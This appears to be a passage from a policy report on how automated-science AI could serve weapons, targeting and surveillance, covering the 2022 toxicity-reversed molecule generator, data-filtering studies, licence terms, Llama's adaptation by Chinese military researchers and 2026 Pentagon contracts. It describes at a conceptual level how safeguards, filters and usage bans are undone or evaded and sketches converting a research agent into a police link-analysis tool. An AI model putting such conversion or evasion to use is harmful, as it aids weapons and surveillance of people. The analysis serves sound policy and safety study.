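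The company had a program that designed new molecules, normally giving higher scores to those it predicted would act on a disease and lower scores to those it predicted would be toxic. For the conference, the staff changed the scoring to reward toxicity. Ekins reports in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that in under six hours, on the company's own server, the program generated about 40,000 molecules that met the chosen threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents. Others were new, and the program predicted that they would be even more toxic. The researchers withheld details of their method. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), they did not make any of the molecules.

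The toxicity is therefore only a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, treats the experiment as proof that such a program is easy to redirect, not that the molecules are poisonous. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) was more dismissive, remarking that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. This is a fair point about states, which have known how to make nerve agents for decades. It is less reassuring if a new compound is missing from the lists that suppliers and customs officers check.

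A design is also only one step towards a weapon. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) write that an attacker must also obtain materials, make the compound in quantity, test it and deploy it. Each step takes skill or resources, and most people would fail at one of them. White works at Edison Scientific, so at least one automated-science company employs someone who studies this problem. But the three researchers aim their safeguards at individuals and small groups. They concede that a state could reproduce the data and models itself, so the safeguards do little to limit military use.

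Treaties do more to restrain states. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban these weapons, and *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* gives their membership as 184 and 193 states. A defence ministry in one of those states cannot openly order a nerve agent, but it can order detectors, antidotes and vaccines. After the 2022 paper, which the company meant as a warning, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency invited Ekins to speak, the FBI telephoned, and several companies and government organisations proposed collaborations. He does not suggest that any of them wanted weapons.

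Biological tools have improved a good deal since then. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch. The virus infects bacteria, not people, but no one had designed a whole genome this way before. The report also cites a study that found high misuse potential in 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools. Of these, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools had high misuse potential and was free for anyone to copy.

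Another survey they cite covered 375 biological AI tools and found safeguards of any kind in only 3%, or about 11 tools. Many of the others could be harmless enough to need none, but a company that builds its system from existing biological tools will seldom find restrictions already in place and will have to add its own.

The evidence on whether AI helps a novice make a weapon is mixed. Researchers study this by giving some people an AI system and others only the internet, and comparing how well they do on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Early studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help. On a test of solving virology lab problems, OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model from 2025, beat 94% of experts.

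Bengio and colleagues add that AI agents can now operate both biological design tools and laboratory equipment. Automated-science companies combine these on purpose. This shortens the route from an idea to a tested molecule, which helps someone developing a poison as much as someone developing a medicine.

### Explosives, heat-resistant materials and chips

Campbell and colleagues class data on highly energetic materials (explosives and propellants) as sensitive. No treaty bans explosives as a class, and every army buys them, as do mines, quarries and airbag makers. To protect its staff, a laboratory may predict which compounds might explode, but a weapons chemist could use the same predictions to choose compounds for explosives.

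Structural materials can have military uses without anyone reversing the ranking. Airlines and missile makers both want parts that are light and strong and that survive great heat, and a filter for harmful results would not flag a better turbine alloy. Governments deal with this by controlling who may receive the material. The Commerce Control List, the US register of dual-use goods, has a category for special materials. The superconductors that Periodic Labs hopes to find could be used in hospital scanners, power cables and the magnetic sensors that navies use to look for submarines.

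Governments also consider advanced chips militarily important. Khlaaf and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of leading-edge semiconductors, including some used to train AI. Its rules can cover foreign products if at least a quarter of their content is controlled American material. Discovery Loop plans to move into chip design, and it says its founders' past work includes AlphaChip, an AI system that lays out a chip's components. A chip that does more calculations per watt is as useful in a drone as in a hospital scanner. The chip cannot identify anyone by itself, so designing it brings a company closer to military hardware than to surveillance.

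### Why machine learning research is harder to confine

A company that only designs medicines can make a fairly strong case that its scope is narrow. Its data describe molecules, and its product is a compound or a list of compounds. It could do serious harm, as the 2022 experiment showed, but the harm would mostly be of one familiar kind. Toxicologists know what to look for, and the company can check its customers' requests.

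Machine learning research, Discovery Loop's first field, usually produces a method, such as a faster way to train a model. A method can be used on data other than the data it was tested on. If a new training procedure reduces errors on protein data, an army may be able to use it on drone footage without showing the footage to anyone, and an inspector who read the code would find nothing military in it.

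The founders' own record at Google contains examples. Their listed achievements include model distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Distillation reduces the computing power needed to run AI on a phone, and it is just as helpful on a drone that has a small battery and may lose its radio link. They also list TensorFlow, a free software library for building machine learning models. In 2018 Google said its work on Project Maven included helping the Pentagon use TensorFlow to recognise objects in images. Google had released the library more than two years earlier for anyone to use for any purpose.

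"Science only" is therefore a much looser restriction for Discovery Loop than "medicines only" would be for a drug company. Discovery Loop could tighten it by keeping its methods private and selling only finished results, such as a design for a solar cell. This would block most of the ways its research could reach an army. Dean does not say whether the early results Discovery Loop shares with other companies include methods.

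A company whose work has a wider range of uses will not necessarily do more harm. Thousands of people work on training methods, so an army that missed one company's improvement would probably find a similar one elsewhere before long. The medicine company's work can be misused in fewer ways, but some of those, such as making a new poison or pathogen, could be far more dangerous than a small gain in the accuracy of image recognition.

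### Do weapons of mass destruction distract from surveillance?

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that policymakers have concentrated on the wrong military risk. Much of the debate about dual-use AI is about whether general-purpose models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers consider this danger hypothetical, while armies already use AI for surveillance and targeting.

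Khlaaf and colleagues also object to the rules that came out of this concern. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In 2024 almost no model was large enough to qualify, so the order did not cover the systems that armed forces were using. A limit on computing power also does not keep personal data out of a model, and they see this data as the link between commercial AI and target lists. They want developers to remove it from training, and they suggest that governments may have to keep military AI entirely separate from commercial models.

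The *International AI Safety Report* supports part of their complaint. Its 2026 edition has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on targeting or state surveillance, and it leaves out privacy, which the 2025 edition covered. Similarly, in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models because of possible biological or chemical misuse. Chemical weapons also have an international watchdog, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose scientific advisers had a working group on AI that produced *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

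But Bengio and colleagues explain the omission by saying that they limited the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They intend it to complement assessments of broader concerns such as privacy and human rights, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel. They also cover cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation, so their attention to weapons of mass destruction did not exclude all other risks. Khlaaf and colleagues don't count hearings, research grants or news stories to show that attention has moved from surveillance to biology, and neglect of surveillance alone would not show that attention to biology caused it. In 2026 the most prominent dispute over military AI, between Anthropic and the Pentagon, was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

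In 2024 they had rather little evidence about general-purpose models. The systems in Gaza were of another type, and several of the other examples were sales pitches, such as an advertisement by the contractor Primer for software that writes targeting reports. The agreements that put general-purpose models on the Pentagon's classified networks in spring 2026 have since made their concern much more concrete. The virus experiment has also made the biological danger they called hypothetical more concrete. Their argument is most convincing when limited to the claim that rules against weapons of mass destruction do not cover surveillance and targeting, whether or not those rules also distract people from these uses.

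A science company that trains its models on molecules holds little of the personal data that worries Khlaaf and colleagues. Its main risks are in chemistry and biology, which regulators already watch. But even good safeguards against poisons and pathogens would not stop it from selling materials to a missile maker or data analysis to a police force.

### Scientific fields and their nearest uses

In the matrix, "excluded" means that work in a field supplies nothing the use particularly needs. "Distant" means that a result would need a lot of further development to serve the use, and "close" means that it could serve the use directly or after a modest change. The marks are judgements about typical work in each field, and they assume software that handles only that field. A general-purpose model inside the system could bring any of these uses closer.

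| Scientific field | Chemical or biological weapons | Explosives, missiles and aircraft | Targeting | Human tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine design, using molecular data only | Close: a program that avoids toxicity can also seek it | Distant: the design software would need new data and a new objective | Excluded: no live sensor feeds or locations | Excluded: the data describe molecules |
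| Pathogen biology and protein design | Close: some tools can design modified toxins or viruses | Excluded: the results have no bearing on these weapons | Excluded: no live sensor feeds or locations | Excluded: the data describe microbes and proteins |
| Human genetics and health records | Distant: knowledge of the body helps only alongside a harmful agent | Excluded: the results have no bearing on these weapons | Distant: the data can identify people but rarely locate them | Close: DNA identifies people and their relatives |
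| Energetic materials | Distant: the design software would need new data and a new objective | Close: armies use explosives and propellants directly | Excluded: no live sensor feeds or locations | Excluded: the data describe materials |
| Alloys, ceramics and superconductors | Excluded: the results contribute little to a toxic or infectious agent | Close: civilian and military buyers want the same properties | Distant: new materials can improve sensors, which others must build | Excluded: the data describe materials |
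| Chip design | Distant: faster chips speed up simulations of molecules | Close: missiles and aircraft need efficient processors | Distant: others must add the sensors, software and data | Distant: others must add the cameras, software and identities |
| Computer vision | Excluded: images of people and places do not help to design an agent | Close: drones and missiles can steer by camera | Close: detecting objects in images is a central part of the task | Close: many methods already extract data about people |
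| Machine learning research | Distant: better models still need biological or chemical data and a laboratory | Distant: better models speed up design, but engineers must build the weapon | Close: an army can apply a new method to its own footage | Close: an agency can apply a new method to its own records |

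## Whether training on science produces a model limited to science

Some scientific AI handles only one field, as the matrix of fields and uses assumes. A model that accepts only protein sequences, for example, can't be used to track people. But most automated-science systems rely on a language model to read and plan, and training on science does little to limit a model that can read ordinary text.

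### Three designs

A specialised model learns from one kind of scientific data. Evo 2, for example, learns from DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained its larger version on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from organisms of every kind (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). Researchers use it to generate new sequences and to judge whether a mutation is likely to do damage. Evo 2 can't do anything useful with a photograph or a question in English, because it was trained only on DNA.

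This limits the trained model but not the methods behind it. Brixi and colleagues also released their training code, and their model design processes sequences of up to a million letters faster than earlier designs. Someone could train the same design on long sequences that have nothing to do with biology, but they would need their own data and a lot of computing power, and the result would be a different model.

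A company can also tune a general language model for science by continuing its training on scientific material. FutureHouse made its chemistry model ether0 this way in 2025, starting from a general model by the French company Mistral. Companies have a commercial reason to do this. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including refining a model for specific tasks.

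Tuning a model on chemistry adds skill without erasing what it learned before, though the model may get somewhat worse at tasks left out of the tuning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the underlying model has it. One reason, according to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), is that harmless and hazardous scientific work use the same technical vocabulary, so a model represents them in much the same way internally, and trying to delete one can damage the other.

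Even a language model trained from scratch on scientific text can learn to do non-scientific tasks. In 2022, Meta trained Galactica mainly on papers, textbooks, reference works and other scientific material. It beat two larger general language models of the time on a set of mostly non-scientific tasks. Papers contain ordinary grammar, argument and arithmetic, and a model learns these along with the science.

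A model can also learn a skill from a tiny share of its data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A complete library of science includes computer vision papers and epidemiologists' studies of how people move, so a model trained only on that library would still learn a fair amount about tracking people.

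A research agent is a program that sends requests to a general model, often one that another company runs, and connects the answers to tools such as a paper search or a laboratory robot. Its developer may not train a model. The agent's capabilities depend on the general model, the provider's restrictions, and the tools and data that the developer connects. The developer directly controls only the tools and data. If the provider upgrades the model, the agent may gain abilities that its developer has never tested.

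Most of the main automated-science systems appear to be research agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe "AI scientists" as agents, usually several working together, that build on the research abilities of large language models. Users of Sakana's AI Scientist can choose among general models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and FutureHouse's agents also rely on general language models. It is less clear what Lila, Periodic and Discovery Loop use, though Le's remark that today's models are poor at proposing ideas suggests that Discovery Loop is at least starting from general ones.

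Many agents also use specialised models as tools. The language model might choose a protein, then use a protein model to predict how a mutation would affect it. Adding the protein model does not make the system narrower, because the language model can still do everything it could do before.

### A research agent given personal records

Suppose a company sells an agent that searches papers, links their findings and ranks the resulting hypotheses. The agent might repeat a discovery that the information scientist Don Swanson made in 1986. Some papers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, tend to have unusually thick blood. Other papers reported that fish oil thins the blood. Swanson was the first to connect the two findings, and he proposed fish oil as a treatment.

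A police force could connect the agent to its records of addresses and phone calls. The agent could then look for two people who never appear in the same record but have both called the same number. That number would link them in the same way that thick blood linked a disease to a food.

| Component | With papers | With personal records | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads abstracts and articles | Reads reports and call records | Nothing |
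| Search tool | Queries a library of papers | Queries a police database | The connection to the database |
| Name matching | Recognises two names for one gene | Decides whether two records concern one person | The matching rules, since many people share a name |
| Linking | Joins findings that share a property | Joins people who share a number or address | The labels |
| Ranking | Prefers hypotheses that are new and plausible | Prefers connections that interest an investigator | The written instructions |
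| Testing | Runs an experiment | Leaves the checking to investigators | Almost everything |

The police force could adapt the agent without retraining the language model. Most of the changes would be to connections and instructions, which are the easiest parts of the agent to replace.

Testing is the main exception. A laboratory can find out whether fish oil thins the blood, and a wrong hypothesis wastes some time and money. No experiment can show that two people are accomplices, and they are the ones harmed if the agent connects them wrongly. The converted agent would therefore be less trustworthy than the original, but an agency willing to put up with false leads could still use it.

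Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI scientists could use electronic health records to form hypotheses about better treatments. A company that supports such work can't refuse all data about people. It would have to distinguish a study of patients from a search for one patient, even though both might query the same table.

Substituting police reports would fail immediately with Evo 2, which can't read them. An agent that used Evo 2 as a tool would simply stop calling it.

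### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Tuning doesn't remove an ability, so developers can try to keep a model from acquiring it. Most research on this concerns biology.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One model learned from all the data. For the others, the researchers first removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms. The stricter filter dropped every flagged document, or about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put back those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

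The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that experts consider a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. When the questions did not list the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models were small by current standards, and the unfiltered one got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, so there was not much knowledge to remove.

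Rathi and Radford tested how precisely a developer can separate related subjects by filtering training data. They tried to remove medicine, again as a harmless stand-in, while keeping biology, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed individual words and phrases instead, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Removing words and phrases slightly lowered their scores in biology but not in other subjects. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than these.

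A developer may want to offer hazardous knowledge to some customers and withhold it from others. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, texts on virology always updated the virology module and only sometimes updated the rest of the model. Switching the module off afterwards had about the same effect as leaving the virology texts out of training. The developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. This would take one training run, whereas producing the same set of models by filtering the training data would take five.

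Developers of biological models have already excluded data from the training of released products. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without virus-related data and without some proteins from organisms on the US Department of Agriculture's list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the exclusion made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little change for other proteins.

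Evo 2's training data included viruses that infect bacteria but not those that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between the model's scores and laboratory measurements of how well mutated proteins from human viruses work. They wanted this result, but nobody can say how much of the weakness comes from the exclusion without comparing Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on the missing viruses.

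Maiwald and colleagues compared smaller protein models trained with and without viral proteins. The widest filter removed 4.8% of the entries. Larger models usually predict the effects of mutations better. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as unfiltered models on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. The 36% figure is a rough estimate, with an error range of 13% to 60%.

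The models lost skill mostly with retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the researchers could not be confident of any change for other families. Excluding only some viruses had little effect on the models' skill with the families that remained. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, which nobody yet knows how to measure for such models.

In language models, the exclusions withstood further training better than safeguards developers add afterwards, but they were not permanent in either language or protein models.

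Even an unmodified model can use hazardous facts it never learned if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on this open-book test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, also warns that a model may acquire missing capabilities through online search tools. A research agent finds papers and passes them to a language model, so a company that filters its training data but connects the agent to every published paper partly undoes the filtering.

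### Why targeting and tracking are harder to leave out

None of these experiments tried to remove the ability to select targets or track people. They dealt with biology and medicine, apart from the other three modules that Roland and colleagues tested. Their results still suggest what would happen if someone tried.

Filtering the training data kept O'Brien and colleagues' models from learning biological facts, but when other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were not consistently harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents. They don't expect it to work for general tendencies, such as producing insults or complying with harmful requests.

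Targeting and tracking fit neither description well. They mostly require skills that a model can learn from almost any part of its data, such as finding an object in a picture or recognizing that two descriptions refer to the same thing. A microscope program that follows one cell through a film does much the same job as a program that follows a person through security footage. The second program needs different training pictures, but a general vision model has usually been trained on many pictures of people already.

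Roland and colleagues tested how well ordinary skills carry over before they turned to real hazards, by removing topics from a collection of two million simple children's stories. A model that had seen no stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training. Rathi and Radford's largest model did far worse when trained without medical documents, only matching an ordinary model with a thirtieth of the computing power. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size and in much else. But a story about a deadline mostly contains things found in other stories, whereas the name of a drug and its side effects may appear only in medical texts. Finding a truck in a photograph is probably more like predicting the story, in that a model can learn much of the skill from other material.

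A developer could also try to remove the underlying skills, but this would make the model much less useful for science. To keep a vision model from learning to detect people and vehicles, the developer would have to discard most pictures of streets, homes and workplaces from its training data. The model would then be poorly suited to a laboratory robot that has to avoid hitting staff. Matching names is just as hard to give up, because a research agent has to work out whether two papers are by the same J. Smith.

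Some parts of targeting and tracking do depend on precise knowledge. To recognise a particular missile launcher, a model needs pictures of that launcher, and good face recognition requires many labelled faces. A science company loses almost nothing by leaving these images out of its training data. It can also remove personal details from text, as Khlaaf and colleagues recommend. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed or redacted personal data from the language model Beam's training data. Such filters make it harder for a user to extract someone's address from the model.

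However, an army or a police force supplies its own records, so it does not need the model to have memorized anyone's address. This is the situation in the open-book test, where filtering made little difference. A model can still find a person's name in one record and compare it with another record, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

A company that sells only protein or crystal models can therefore rely on their training data to prevent their use in targeting and tracking, but a company that sells research agents can't, however carefully it chooses the data. If it hosts the agent itself, it can still limit which databases the agent connects to. An agent that can open only a library of papers and a laboratory's instruments is much less useful to an intelligence agency. Discovery Loop would find this harder than a drug company would, because its agents are supposed to write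 code and train new models, and either activity can produce a tool for tracking people that the original system didn't include.

A direct test would not be difficult by the standards of this research. Researchers could train one model on everything and another on everything except military and surveillance material, then compare how well the two track cars through a film or match fictional people across invented records. If ordinary skills carry over as well as they did in the children's stories, the models should perform about equally.

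## Restrictions in licences, usage policies and contracts

Training does little to keep a research agent away from military and surveillance work, so its developer has to rely largely on written terms. Google DeepMind's terms for two of its biology models bar companies from using them but allow government bodies, which could include a military laboratory. In 2026 OpenAI and Google signed contracts with the Pentagon that mention autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon is the first to interpret that wording. Once the public can download a model, even a clear ban on military use is very hard to enforce.

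### The parts of a restriction

A licence permits someone to use a model, a program or data on stated conditions. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a product, and the provider can usually change it without asking them. A negotiated contract binds only the parties that sign it and may replace the provider's usual policy. The strength of a restriction depends on whom it binds, which uses it names, what exceptions it makes, who interprets it and what happens after a breach.

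The licence for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how DNA regulates genes, covers all of these points. Under Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), the restrictions apply to the trained model, its predictions and anything derived from them. They bind the person who downloads the model and their employer. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the terms, and anyone who publishes predictions must attach a notice that conditions apply. The source code has a separate open-source licence that permits any use.

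Google's terms for the model forbid commercial work, clinical use, most training of other models, and "dangerous, illegal or malicious activities". They do not mention weapons, military work or surveillance. Universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies may use the model. The terms therefore exclude a start-up looking for a cancer drug, but a defence ministry's biology laboratory could argue that it qualifies as a government body. If Google objected that weapons research is dangerous, the laboratory could answer that it is developing vaccines.

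There is an exception for journalism. Companies may also receive AlphaGenome's predictions indirectly, through a scientific paper or an open-source release.

Google can withdraw permission from anyone it "reasonably believes" has broken the terms, and disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California. But for US federal bodies this choice of court applies only as far as federal law allows, and for other government bodies the terms specify no court or governing law. Google would therefore find the terms hardest to enforce against governments, which are also the most likely military users.

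After a breach, the user must delete every copy. Google can also ask a court for an order to stop the misuse, but it has to discover the breach first. The terms state that this may take a while in scientific research, and they let Google bring a claim for at least two years after it finds out.

### What science products say about armies

Government bodies, but not companies, can also request Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Google controls copies of this model more tightly than copies of AlphaGenome. Applicants give their name, country and organisation, and a web page confirming that the organisation exists. Google can turn anyone down. Applicants may not share the model's weights outside their organisation, and each file contains an identifier linked to the request, so Google could trace a leaked copy to the person who asked for it.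 Google could therefore refuse a weapons laboratory, but the key terms on the form do not require it to.

The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Biohub, a biomedical research organisation funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, forbids activities that pose a risk of bodily harm, "including military applications", as well as developing or handling weapons. Biohub may monitor use and suspend accounts. The wording could ban every military application as inherently risky or only those that could hurt someone, so it is not entirely clear whether an army doctor could design a vaccine under the policy.

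The satellite company Open Cosmos has drafted a more precise restriction. Its *Data Product License Agreement* for one of its image products bans "military offensive operations, weapons targeting, or targeting-support purposes". The ban also covers anything derived from the images, and some resellers must include equivalent restrictions in their customers' contracts. Because the clause restricts uses rather than customers, an army could buy the images to plan flood relief, but a civilian contractor could not use them to prepare a target list. The term "targeting-support" also covers an analyst who locates a target building but leaves the choice of weapon to someone else.

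An automated-science company could ban both military customers and the use of its work for targeting. A ban on military customers is easier to check. A ban on targeting also covers civilian contractors, but it requires the company to know what each customer is doing. Edison Scientific, Lila and Periodic have no known published restriction of either kind, though their contracts with individual customers may contain one.

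### Llama and the limits of a public licence

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama language models, so anyone can run and modify them on their own computers. Its usage policy for Llama banned military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes of the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a version of Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. The researchers had described the tool in a paper that June. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and against its policy.

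Meta could do little more than object, because it had no account to close and could not delete copies of the model on other people's computers. A lawsuit against a Chinese military institute would have had little chance of success. The failure of Meta's ban may have made little military difference, since Reuters did not show that the Chinese army had put ChatBIT into service, and the researchers could have started from another open model.

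A few days after the report, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 for several more allies and NATO. The policy that Meta published with Llama 4 in April 2025 kept the general ban on military use, so only approved American and allied users may do military work with the model.

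The ban probably did restrain American contractors, who can be sued and would not want to build a product on a model they had no right to use. A science company that publishes its model weights can likewise expect its licence to influence companies that care about their legal position, but it will have to rely on the goodwill of everyone else.

### Any lawful use

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can negotiate with each government customer. How much say it has depends partly on how the government buys. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that when a US agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the seller's usage policy is the starting point. Sellers routinely restrict what the government may do with their products.

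Agencies can also use an "other transaction", a type of agreement for research and prototypes that is exempt from the main federal purchasing rules. The two sides negotiate its terms. In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements of this type, each worth up to $200 million, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A procurement record on HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement.

When OpenAI won a $200 million Pentagon contract, it said that the Pentagon had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. Those policies still forbade developing weapons, but OpenAI had removed their ban on "military and warfare" uses the year before.

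In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an any-lawful-use clause in all its contracts for AI services within 180 days. Such a clause lets a government use a model for every purpose the law allows. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that in the same memo Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. He apparently wanted to remove models' technical refusals as well as contractual restrictions.

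The clause removes the seller's power to object to legal uses, which include many military ones. It does not make any illegal use legal. If a company licensed a materials system to a defence laboratory for battery research on these terms, the laboratory could also use it to design missile parts.

Civilian agencies may ask for the same thing. By March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, had drafted a clause for civilian AI contracts. Tech Policy Press quotes it as requiring an "irrevocable" licence "for any lawful Government purpose". According to Tillipman, the draft would also prohibit a system from refusing to produce outputs because of the supplier's policies. If the government adopts that wording, the clause could apply to science companies that sell only to civilian agencies.

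### The terms of the 2026 Pentagon contracts

Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to accept two exceptions to terms allowing any lawful use. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) called them "hard limits" on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon refused and later designated the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted any-lawful-use terms or similar ones. Google also accepted such terms.

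In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) describes the negotiations, relying partly on private sources. The Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable the AI "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought this phrase would let the Pentagon decide that no override was appropriate. By the end, the main obstacle was reportedly the Pentagon's wish to analyse large amounts of public and commercially held data about Americans.

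Anthropic's limits would still have permitted much military work. They did not cover surveillance of foreigners or selecting targets for a person to approve. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, generated proposed targets during the US campaign in Iran. A science company that copied Anthropic's two limits could therefore still have its system used for targeting.

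OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", but bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Read by itself, this clause would stop applying to a weapon if the department changed its policy to no longer require human control of that weapon.

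OpenAI says this cannot happen because the contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stood when OpenAI signed it. The published text supports this only in part. It dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (25 January 2023) but not the surveillance laws it mentions. Tillipman concludes that nobody can settle the point without the full contract.

OpenAI added a surveillance clause in March after criticism from the public and employees. Under the clause, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data that the government has bought. OpenAI also says the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services.

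Tillipman worries about the word "intentionally", because an analyst with another purpose could still produce information about particular Americans as a by-product. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, looked for loopholes in the clause as an unscrupulous government lawyer might. He argued that "surveillance" has a narrow meaning in US intelligence law that excludes the analysis of purchased data. He also argued that "tracking" implies following someone over time, so an analyst could still run a single search for phones near a certain street on a certain day. But Carson considered the new language an improvement if the government applies it in good faith, since current law lets agencies analyse purchased data on Americans with few limits.

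Google's contract with the Pentagon is classified, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* traces the published details to an anonymous source quoted by The Information. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* repeats the main wording. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". According to Tom's Hardware, Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

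| Subject | Anthropic (terms it sought) | OpenAI (signed in February, amended in March) | Google (signed in April, as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | "Shall not be intentionally used" for it; NSA needs a new agreement | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance |
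| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Safety filters | Under negotiation | OpenAI says it keeps full discretion | Google must help to adjust them on request |
| Company's power to object | Power to enforce its two limits | OpenAI says it can terminate after a breach | No veto over lawful operational decisions |

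### "Shall not", "should not" and "appropriate"

In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty whose violation is a breach, while "should not" usually expresses an expectation. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's main purchasing rulebook, has long defined "should" as a course to follow unless it is inappropriate in the circumstances. That definition does not automatically govern a classified agreement, and a court might give the sentence some weight because both parties agreed to it. Still, Google would find it harder than OpenAI to prove a breach. Alex Turner, then at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

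A restriction worded as "shall not" can also be weak. Under OpenAI's original text, the system "shall not" be used for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which were a list of existing laws and orders. An agency that followed those laws as it understood them would comply.

"Appropriate human oversight" does not specify how much a person must do. An officer might study each target for an hour, approve a list of a hundred in a few minutes, or switch on a system and watch it work. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every strike. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to write a five-second minimum into law, though that is hardly enough time to question a target. The group argues that an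 operator with less time can only approve what the machine proposes without checking it.

Google's clause is also ambiguous, because "without appropriate human oversight and control" may apply only to autonomous weapons or to mass surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the clause does not cover mass surveillance of Americans that officials supervise properly.

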